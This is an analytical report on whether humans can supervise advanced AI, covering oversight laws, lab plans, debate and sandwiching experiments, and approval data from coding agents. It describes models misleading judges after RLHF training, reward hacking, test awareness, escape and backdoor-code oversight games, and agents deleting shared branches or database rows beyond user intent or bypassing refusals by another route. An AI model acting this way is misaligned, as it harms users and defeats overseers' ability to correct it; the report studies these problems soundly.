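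Most industries have automated by relaxing checks on proven systems, and keeping every check would be wasteful. But doing so is riskier here for two reasons. People can become worse at monitoring a system that has performed steadily, as in Parasuraman's simulator study, so the remaining human checks may weaken just as the organisation removes others. And a model that recognises tests can build up a good record that is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. The Consensus lists such test awareness as a major problem, though that doesn't mean every record of good behaviour is misleading.

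The main report expresses more doubt about the human role than the companion does. AI companies now use AI internally to oversee other AI, and the people in charge may struggle to understand whether that oversight works. The report calls human involvement essential but warns that debate and similar methods might not extend to superhuman systems. It adds that better oversight methods could be used to build AI that people can't reliably monitor. The report doesn't claim to solve this problem but makes it a research priority. For agents already in use, it asks for separate safeguards, such as stop mechanisms the agent can't interfere with and ways to undo its actions.

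### Article 14 and other laws

Lawmakers have mostly required human oversight without showing that people can provide it. The best-known example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The degree of oversight depends on the risk, the context and how autonomously the system acts.

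For most systems, then, someone on the loop could satisfy Article 14, which does not require a human in the loop. But for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Requiring separate confirmation is sensible, since working in pairs didn't help Skitka's students.

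The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, though teaching Skitka's students about the bias helped only partly.

Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. EU negotiators have since agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules. The delay gives standards bodies time to work out what effective oversight means, which the Act largely leaves to them. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) objects that the Act's claim for oversight is "asserted without evidence" and that human-in-the-loop rules could become an empty procedure. As a remedy, the World Economic Forum article suggests requiring organisations to show that their overseers can actually override the system.

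Ben Green, who studies public policy and algorithms, found the same weakness in the 41 policies he surveyed for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that people generally can't do what these policies require, and that the policies make matters worse by lending legitimacy to faulty algorithms. He proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that their human oversight works, and then get public approval.

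Green's criticism of the policies is persuasive, but "can't" is too strong as a general rule. Even poor reviewers, like those in Michigan's fraud cases, may be better than none. Given that uncertainty, he is right to demand evidence, because the agency would then have to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

### The texts compared

| Text | Where the person sits | What the person must manage | Do the planners argue that people can? | If it fails | Kind of claim |
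|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, 2018 | Final judge, largely through a model | Judging the last disputed point | They proposed experiments | Select or train better judges | Assumes |
| Recursive reward modelling, 2018 | Judge with AI help | Evaluating results | Yes, for many tasks | Errors can spread to later models | Assumes |
| OpenAI's alignment plan, 2023 | Supervisor of the first automated researcher | Reviewing alignment research | Yes, because reviewing is easier | Tests on deliberately misaligned models should reveal it | Moves people to reviewing |
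| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Judge with AI help, handler of exceptions, source of values | Giving sound verdicts and expressing values | Yes | Limits on access, and monitoring | Moves people, and predicts a lasting need for their values |
| OpenAI's research plan, 2026 | Sets priorities, judges results, decides whether to pause or release | Understanding the work of many agents | Hardly | Slow or stop | Moves people to directing |
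| OpenAI's Model Spec, 2026 | Author of rules, giver of instructions | Stating aims and responding to warnings | It concerns authority more than ability | The model should report it | Requires |
| Microsoft's draft code, 2026 | Controller | Stopping the model when necessary | It concerns authority more than ability | The model should fail the task | Requires |
| Anthropic's constitution, 2026 | Author of principles, overseer | Noticing when the model needs correction | It argues that oversight is needed | The model's own values | Requires, for now |
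| Taylor and colleagues, 2026 | Auditor and investigator, behind AI monitors | Interpreting the evidence | They expect the evidence to get worse | Newer methods as fallbacks | Warns |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Selected checkpoints and exceptions | Deciding the flagged cases | Partly | Stop the agent and undo its actions | Requires, and moves people |
| Article 14 | Mostly on the loop | Understanding, overriding and stopping | Hardly | The overseer stops the system | Requires |

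Most of the texts in the table require a human role or move it elsewhere, and very few plainly predict that it will continue. The closest to a prediction is the claim that people will always be needed to say what they value, which is partly true by definition. So the charge that planners simply expect people to stay, as Carty expected operators to stay, doesn't fit what they have written.

It is fair to make the narrower criticism that most of the texts give little evidence that anyone will understand enough to do the tasks they assign to humans. The tasks in the third column have become broader and harder as people have moved away from individual actions. Approving a command required understanding that command, but deciding whether to release a system requires understanding thousands of experiments.

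### How planners answer the charge of naivety

Many planners would accept much of this. Leike and Sutskever started from the premise that people can't supervise AI much smarter than themselves. The Singapore contributors accept that people can't approve every action, and OpenAI concedes that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Their defence is that they have no complete alternative and are working to close the gap.

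Some add that human supervision has to work only for a while. Under the 2023 plan, people need to align one roughly human-level automated researcher, which can then help to align the next. This makes the task smaller but concentrates the risk in the handover. To decide whether the first automated researcher is trustworthy, people have to judge its work on alignment, a subject in which experts still disagree about basic questions and a wrong answer may look convincing. Judging that work is much more like reviewing the long contract than counting primes. The handover could succeed if reviewing such work is much easier than producing it, and researchers have begun to test whether it is.

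Data & Society replies that agents will always need oversight because failure is an ordinary part of how they work. That may be a good reason to want a person there, but the telephone companies and stock exchanges removed people who were still doing something useful. The reply also leaves open who will be competent to do the job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) addresses competence more directly, arguing that organisations will have to pay to maintain their overseers' expertise, while productivity targets reward staff for accepting the AI's output quickly. It also accepts that real-time oversight may be infeasible for some systems, which will need limits built in before they are deployed.

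Of the replies, OpenAI's promise to stop has the most evidence behind it, because the company did pause some training in July. But that pause lasted two weeks and followed a break-in that nobody could dispute. It would be harder to stop for months because the company's researchers no longer understood results that looked excellent, and OpenAI hasn't said how little they would have to understand before it stopped.

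## Experiments that test whether people can supervise stronger AI

Since 2022, researchers have tested whether people can judge the work of an AI that knows more than they do, mostly with questions that have known answers and that the AI sometimes gets wrong. People usually do better with the AI's help than without it, but they rarely do better than the AI alone. In one of the largest recent experiments, people who had help from an AI caught fewer of its mistakes than people who had no help.

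### Sandwiching

An experimenter has to know the right answer to score a reviewer, but scalable oversight is meant for work that nobody can check directly. The usual compromise is *sandwiching*. The experimenter picks a subject in which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to match the experts with only the model to help them, and the experimenter scores their answers against the experts'. For instance, people with no legal training might question a chatbot about contract law, and a lawyer would mark their answers.

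*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* describes an early experiment in which people answered multiple-choice exam questions and, under a time limit, questions about long texts. People who chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did unaided.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and suggested a less encouraging explanation. On the exam questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were significantly less likely to be right. Many of them may simply have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest.

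That strategy can look like oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 four-choice questions and guesses the rest, getting about 47 right. The model gets 70% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person answers the 30 and copies the model on the other 70, the expected score is 30 + 49 = 79, which is higher than either would score alone, even though the person hasn't evaluated any arguments. Once the model knows everything the person knows, the strategy scores the same as the model.

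Even a clean success would show only that a method can raise non-experts to the level of experts. Researchers would still be guessing whether it would help experts judge an AI that is better than all of them. The models in these experiments also mostly make honest mistakes. In Recchia and colleagues' own experiment, many of the people who caught the model out did so by getting it to contradict itself, which a model skilled at deception would avoid. Jain and colleagues point out that as AI improves, researchers will also find it harder to get reliable answers to grade against. Failures are easier to interpret. If a method doesn't help people supervise a model that experts can still correct, there is little reason to rely on it for a stronger one.

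### Judging debates

In a debate, the judge at least hears from a debater with a reason to expose the AI's mistakes. Debate didn't make judges more accurate in the earliest trials, where people argued both sides in one or two turns. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) revived interest in the method. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't see, then argued for different answers to a question about it. They could quote the story, and software checked whether each quotation was genuine. The researchers trained 30 human judges and kept 21, chosen for how much they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts.

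The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were more accurate with debate, and their accuracy rose further when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, because persuasion helped the honest side more. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. This is good evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the judge can trust the quotations.

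The hidden story is also the experiment's main weakness. The judges were ignorant only because they weren't shown the text, and the verified quotations gave them pieces of it. Reviewers of a research result or a long contract can often see all of it and still not understand it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker models as judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but it clearly beat letting the judge answer unaided only on tasks with a hidden text.

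Two later experiments returned to human judges and included people with mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of its human judges started with a false general belief about the subject. Its debaters were more capable than the judges but had no hidden text, which is closer to the situation that debate is meant for.

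| Judges | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Accuracy before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, people | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, models | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues, people | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, people | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.4% → 76.6% | 85.3% → 79.0% |
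| *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, GPT-5.2 | – | 84.9% → 90.4% |

In the Khan rows, the starting figures come from judges who answered without any adviser.

Debate helped people in all three experiments, but how much it helped is less clear. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, the percentages imply that 92 people judged a debate, so the final accuracy of 57.6% has a margin of about ten points either way. Their accuracy improved significantly, but the final score is hard to distinguish from chance. Debate may have corrected false beliefs without making people reliable judges. Pooling verdicts seems to help. When the researchers combined the judges' votes and gave confident judges more weight, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having the judges discuss the debate afterwards added nothing.

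Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat. Experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. In ordinary use, an AI argues for its own answer, so a judge who always believes it scores the same as the AI. Researchers call this setup *open consultancy*. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

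The fair baseline depends on the risk in question. If the AI makes honest mistakes, a method has no obvious use unless it beats simply believing the AI. Simply believing an AI that might lie is unsafe, so in that case a consultant that is wrong half the time is a reasonable test. Kenton and colleagues found some support for debate here. When the AI chose the wrong side by itself, their model judges noticed much more often if a second AI argued against it. When the AI chose correctly, the opposing argument lowered the judges' accuracy only slightly.

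Most of these experiments use debaters that were not trained against the judge, and such training could change the results. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people recruited from universities and a freelancing site checked answers from models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback on reading and programming questions. After the training, people's approval rose by more than the models' accuracy did, and people accepted wrong answers more often. The researchers measured the increase in accepted wrong answers on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the questions were the same and the answers had become more convincing.

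### More confident in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues tested two simple methods on people who knew the AI was usually but not always right. The questions came from contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI answered 75% of the questions correctly.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, questioned a chatbot about them and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the chatbot was more accurate, so they would have done better to accept its answers. Half of them had first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers, a kind of one-round debate. This group scored 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group also did better than the others on the questions that the chatbot got wrong, though the researchers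 had not planned that comparison. Offering a bonus made no measurable difference.

The second experiment gave people a much better chance. The 106 participants were freelancers who had already done well on a small version of the task. They worked through 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes available for each. They could search the web but not use AI. Everyone saw the answer and reasoning of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Half also got a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its work.

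The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%. The quality of the list may be part of the reason, since experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to lead anywhere useful. But both groups became more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. The researchers suspect that people who confirmed one of the AI's claims took this as support for its conclusion. If so, this is more troubling than ordinary automation bias, because these people checked the AI's claims and became more confident as a result.

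Another ten people answered the questions using web searches, without seeing an AI answer. They also averaged 73%. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answer, and two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all of that group. This may mean little with only ten people, but it would be consistent with the AI's answer pulling both good and bad researchers towards the AI's own score. That would not hurt the average, but it would lower the scores of the best reviewers.

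Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) cautioned that such results provide little evidence about scalable oversight as a whole, because they tried only simple methods. That seems right, but the experiments do set a standard for more elaborate methods, which ought to work better than simply believing the AI.

### Evidence without the verdict

Telling people what the AI concluded may be the wrong kind of help. Jain and colleagues divided fact-checking between an AI and people, and also tested nine ways of helping the people with the 280 sentences where the AI was unsure. The AI had already searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict, so the researchers could choose which of these to show. A separate group of about 70 people tried each version.

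| What people saw | Their accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Their accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |
| The same, with reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly lower than with no help |
| Two write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

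People who saw the reasoning and the verdict followed the AI whether it was right or wrong, so on balance they gained nothing. The quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. People also relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence but no evidence. The opposing write-ups, a one-round debate, apparently had no effect. They were twice as long as anything else shown, and people may not have read them.

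The AI alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, and a majority vote of unaided people was right on 80.6%. Sending the 280 doubtful sentences to people raised the AI's score to 89.3%, and giving those people the quotations raised it to 91.3%, or about 69 more correct sentences than the AI alone. This is the clearest case so far in which adding people improved the results of an AI that was more accurate than they were.

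Some of the 91.3% result may be due to practice, since many of the people who produced it had taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, unaided people scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made them do worse. The researchers also chose the cut-off for "unsure" using the same sentences they scored, which probably inflates the combination's score a little.

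Rishub Jain, who co-led that study, later led two attempts to get the same effect across a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and AI together scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor predictor of which ones. On the questions where the AI was least confident, showing people the two answers it rated most likely raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. That was about the same as the AI's own 37.7%, and most of the improvement came from people adopting the AI's correct answers. Splitting questions into smaller parts helped with long texts and factual searches but not with spotting deception. The parts tended to ask what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI in it was deceiving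 someone.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used tasks closer to real oversight, such as spotting lies by a model or unsafe plans by an AI agent. They chose tasks that models find hard and collected answers from 416 people on 3,957 items. The majority answer of three people was right on 62.5% of items, and the AI's answer was right on 65.3%. The people and the AI often failed on different items, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%.

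Help from the AI reduced that advantage. In 1,000 items with the study's proportions, the AI would get 347 wrong, and unaided people would answer 127 of those correctly. People who saw three candidate answers from the AI would answer only about 71 of them correctly, but would gain about 48 correct answers on the 653 items the AI gets right. Their total would therefore drop by only eight, and a manager who looked at overall accuracy would hardly notice that people were missing nearly half of the errors they caught unaided. Accuracy at recognising detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. Shi and colleagues treat these as observational comparisons, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the fall.

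They also tried 260 ways of setting up a system that chooses between the person's answer and the AI's. Even with the best rule for each, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two alone. So people still know things that the AI doesn't, but nobody has found a dependable way to tell when to ask them, which a plan needs if it passes only "uncertain" cases to a person.

### Oversight as a contest with ratings

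None of these experiments tells a planner how quickly oversight gets harder as the AI pulls ahead. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure it by treating oversight as a game. A *Guard* tries to catch or contain a *Houdini*, which tries to get past it. Language models play both parts. Each gets a rating on the Elo scale, which chess players use, and the ratings give the Guard's chance of winning:

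*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ₕ − *E*g) / 400))

Here *E*ₕ is the Houdini's rating and *E*g is the Guard's. If the ratings are equal, the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini is 200 points ahead, the Guard wins 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or 24% of the time, and if the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins 1 time in 11, or 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one particular game. Engels and colleagues measured general ability using Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. A model with more general ability isn't always much better at a given game. In debate, stronger models were better judges but hardly any better at fooling a judge, which is the result an overseer would want. In a game about hiding malicious code in a program, stronger models improved more at hiding the code than at finding it.

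The researchers then asked whether a chain of overseers would help. In the chain, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. OpenAI's 2023 plan for an automated alignment researcher was similar. Suppose the AI to be overseen is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, but attacking is hard enough that the two have equal ratings in the game. Suppose also that each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role.

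With a single check, the Guard wins 50% of the time. If a model halfway between the Guard and the final AI is added, it first plays Houdini. It is rated 200 points below the Guard, so the Guard wins 76% of the time. If that check succeeds, the halfway model becomes the Guard, with a 200-point lead over the final AI, and also wins 76% of the time. The chance that both checks succeed is 0.76 × 0.76, or 58%. With four smaller steps, each check succeeds 85% of the time, but the chance that all four succeed is only 52%. Adding steps therefore helps only up to a point, because every check has to succeed.

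Engels and colleagues used the slopes they had measured and the best number of steps for each game to estimate the Guard's chance of winning against an AI 400 points above it in general ability.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice malicious code in a program | 10.0% |
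| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The debate figure is the least impressive of the four, because a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. The other three are low enough to worry anyone who hopes to bootstrap oversight from weak models to strong ones. But these are toy games in which researchers told the models to misbehave. In the code game, stronger attackers more often wrote malicious code that worked, but they didn't hide it better, and much of it would have been obvious to a person. The 10% figure doesn't estimate a human reviewer's chance of success, because no humans played.

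### When a model is the judge

Kenton and colleagues describe their model judges as "stand-ins for human judges". They used models to save money and time, and their experiment needed about five million model calls, which would be impossible with people. They recommended repeating the work with human judges.

Two studies use debate to train a model or to score its answers for training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model solved mathematics problems, a second criticised the solutions, and a weaker model decided who was right. Without the critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Adding the critic kept the judge accurate throughout training and raised the solver's peak accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise treats debate more as a way to produce training rewards than as a way to help people.

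Counting these two, nine of the experiments described so far date from 2025 or 2026. Five of them used a model as judge, usually one weaker than the AI under supervision, and three of those five had no human judges. All five concern debate or similar contests. The other four used only human judges and tested other kinds of help, apart from brief one-round versions of debate. Nine studies are too few to show how common model judges are across the field. The split between human and model judges is more uneven by number of decisions than by number of studies. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* analyses 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models.

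A model could safely stand in for a human judge if it responded to each method as people do. Khan and colleagues found some evidence of this, since both people and models did best with debate and worst with no help, although the models were less accurate throughout. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* reports less agreement. Debate helped people and GPT-5.2 but apparently hurt Claude Sonnet 4, and the accuracy of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%. A researcher who had tested only one of those models could have concluded either that debate helps people or that it hurts them, depending on the model. Model judges are therefore useful for finding methods worth trying, but they are a poor basis for claiming that a method will work with human judges.

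When a model judge provides the training signal, it is the actual judge rather than a stand-in for a person. This departs less from the original plan than it may seem, because Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a model trained on human verdicts should do most of the judging. But their model was supposed to learn from people who had judged debates. The mathematics experiment used no human verdicts on debates, and its judge was an ordinary weaker model that its developers left unchanged. The researchers could tell that training had worked because software can check the answers to mathematics problems.

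Accuracy, like cost, will probably favor using models instead of people as judges. Rahman and colleagues found that models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged debates correctly 78.5% of the time, against 70.1% for people, and suggested that such models might supervise frontier AI. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, five commercial models without planted beliefs scored between 79% and 96% after debate, while people scored 57.6%. The comparison is unfair to the people, because the researchers made sure about half of them started with a false belief. Still, a developer who wanted the most accurate verdicts would have chosen a model, even one that debate had made less accurate. The researchers conclude that debate is promising for human oversight and that fully automated pipelines are a concern.

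Researchers in this area are already moving away from using humans as judges. It is harder to say whether companies are doing the same in their own training, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a frontier developer using these methods in production.

### Can people check automated alignment research?

Several plans rely on the hardest application of human supervision, which is reviewing alignment research done by AI. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, that each tried to train one fault, such as deception or flattery, out of a model. Starting from ideas written by people didn't improve the agents' results, and the researchers suggest that such agents may not need guidance from experienced humans. However, the researchers chose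 faults that have public tests, so an agent could check its own progress without asking anyone. They contrast these faults with problems such as scalable oversight itself, which have no such tests.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines those problems. It argues that even agents that aren't trying to sabotage anything may produce research that looks compelling but contains systematic errors, and that people will find these errors harder to spot than the ones human researchers make. The research could pass extensive human checks and indicate that the next model is safe when it isn't. This is a prediction, but it fits what happened to the freelancers who spent 20 minutes checking GPT-4 and became more confident in its wrong answers.

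The paper's suggested test is in effect sandwiching for alignment research. Experts would judge which pieces of research are sound, and experimenters would measure how much each oversight method helps less expert people reach the same judgments. The test should also include a group that simply believes the AI, and it should report how many of the AI's errors each group catches, because that number can fall even when overall accuracy doesn't. The test couldn't reveal errors that the experts also missed.

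## Coding agents: human approval in observed use

People in those experiments judged answers, while millions of users of coding agents have been deciding whether an AI may run its next command on their computer. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and fetches material from the internet to finish a programming task. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, at first asked the user before running a command or changing a file, so a person had to approve most of its actions. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic reviewer the default for individual and team subscribers. The reviewer is a second model that allows or blocks each action, so by default most actions no longer need a person's approval.

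### How the default changed

Anthropic's main reason was *approval fatigue*. People who have to approve many actions, nearly all harmless, stop looking closely at them. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic puts average use of the tool at 20 hours a week, so a developer might face dozens or hundreds of requests a day.

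About 62% of users had already turned off the checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. For these people, the automatic reviewer added a check where there had been none.

The new arrangement, called auto mode, lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review. Most other actions go to the reviewer. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at more length about anything it flagged. It sees what the user asked for and what the agent is about to do, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't persuade it to approve an action.

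In an example from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code), and Claude began deleting branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode involves the user again.

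In March, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It also missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who checked every action carefully, but by August it had evidence that few people did.

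On 22 October the company announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its other Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### The study with 1,053 testers

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, since most requests are harmless. As with other monitoring work, the way to find out is to plant an error, here a request that users should refuse.

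Anthropic ran this test with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automatic reviewer.

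The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the reviewer blocked 937 (89%). The reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the reviewer had allowed. Subtraction gives 137 commands that both blocked and 110 that both allowed.

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
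| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The table suggests that a person adds little as a second check. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is barely better than the reviewer alone. People caught about 15% of the commands that the reviewer caught but only 5% of those it missed. In the study of medical diagnoses, by contrast, doctors and AI models did better together because they made different mistakes. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many distinct commands it used. If there were only a few, one or two that were hard to recognise could account for much of the overlap between what people missed and what the reviewer missed.

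People also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This fits the older laboratory research on vigilance, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different testers. Unless the vendor randomized when the command appeared, the testers who had reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

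Fatigue also can't be the whole explanation, because testers who had seen few requests still approved five out of six dangerous commands. They may never have read the requests carefully, or may not have understood them.

Anthropic tested its own product in an artificial setting before making it the default, and it had a commercial interest in the result because auto mode lets customers run agents for longer. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer guarding a real database would probably look harder. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers blocked, so readers can't compare their false alarms with the reviewer's. Real users probably catch more than the testers' 13.6% of dangerous commands, but they would have to catch them more than six times as often to match the reviewer, which would be surprising.

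Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps to suit the task, and a model graded the harm.

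### What users do on their own projects

Users had been moving away from step-by-step approval well before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and Claude's next stop. Anthropic interprets the difference as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. In this report's terms, they move from being in the loop to being on the loop.

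That is partly convincing. But an agent that doesn't pause for approval also gives its user more occasions to interrupt, and people mostly interrupted for reasons other than safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons was to stop a dangerous action, though Claude itself classified the reasons. Users were steering the work, which is useful but doesn't show that they would have noticed a bad command.

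Human involvement was also lower on harder work. For agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks. Claude partly made up for this by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The person then depends on the machine to detect that something needs attention, as pilots do with the cockpit alarms that replaced the flight engineer.

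People seem to engage more with broader questions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Users know best whether a plan fits what they want, but judging a permission request often requires knowing what an obscure command will do. Someone may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the 39% rejection rate shows that people read plans and have opinions about them, but it doesn't show that they would find a hidden danger.

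### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI made a similar but optional change to Codex, its coding agent, in April 2026. Codex works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area where it can act freely, and needs approval to do anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff, describes what happened to a typical 10,000 actions inside the company. Codex took 9,280 of them within the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would previously have interrupted a person, but the automatic reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

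A person who would have made 720 decisions now makes three. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", which is formally correct because the same actions still need approval. But the difference for the user is large. A user who isn't watching can't interrupt, and will learn about the 713 approved actions afterwards or not at all. A user can override a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer may refuse again.

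In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far. That is close to Anthropic's 89%, but the companies used different cases, so the figures don't show which reviewer is better. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the system isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

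### Evidence from outside the companies

Developers describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's testers were. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. About three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain more control over the computer. If developers generally did so, far more than one in seven of Anthropic's testers should have stopped at a clearly dangerous command.

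A third of the respondents admitted that they had become less careful over time. The true share may be higher, because people tend to overrate their own diligence, and volunteers for a survey about permissions may care about them more than most. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then found the requests repetitive and "stopped caring". Another refused several requests, but the agent carried on by a different route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

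Even a user who reads an approval request carefully may be unable to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. Failures of human review contributed to 105 of these. In 80 of the 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request hadn't shown what the command would do. For instance, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

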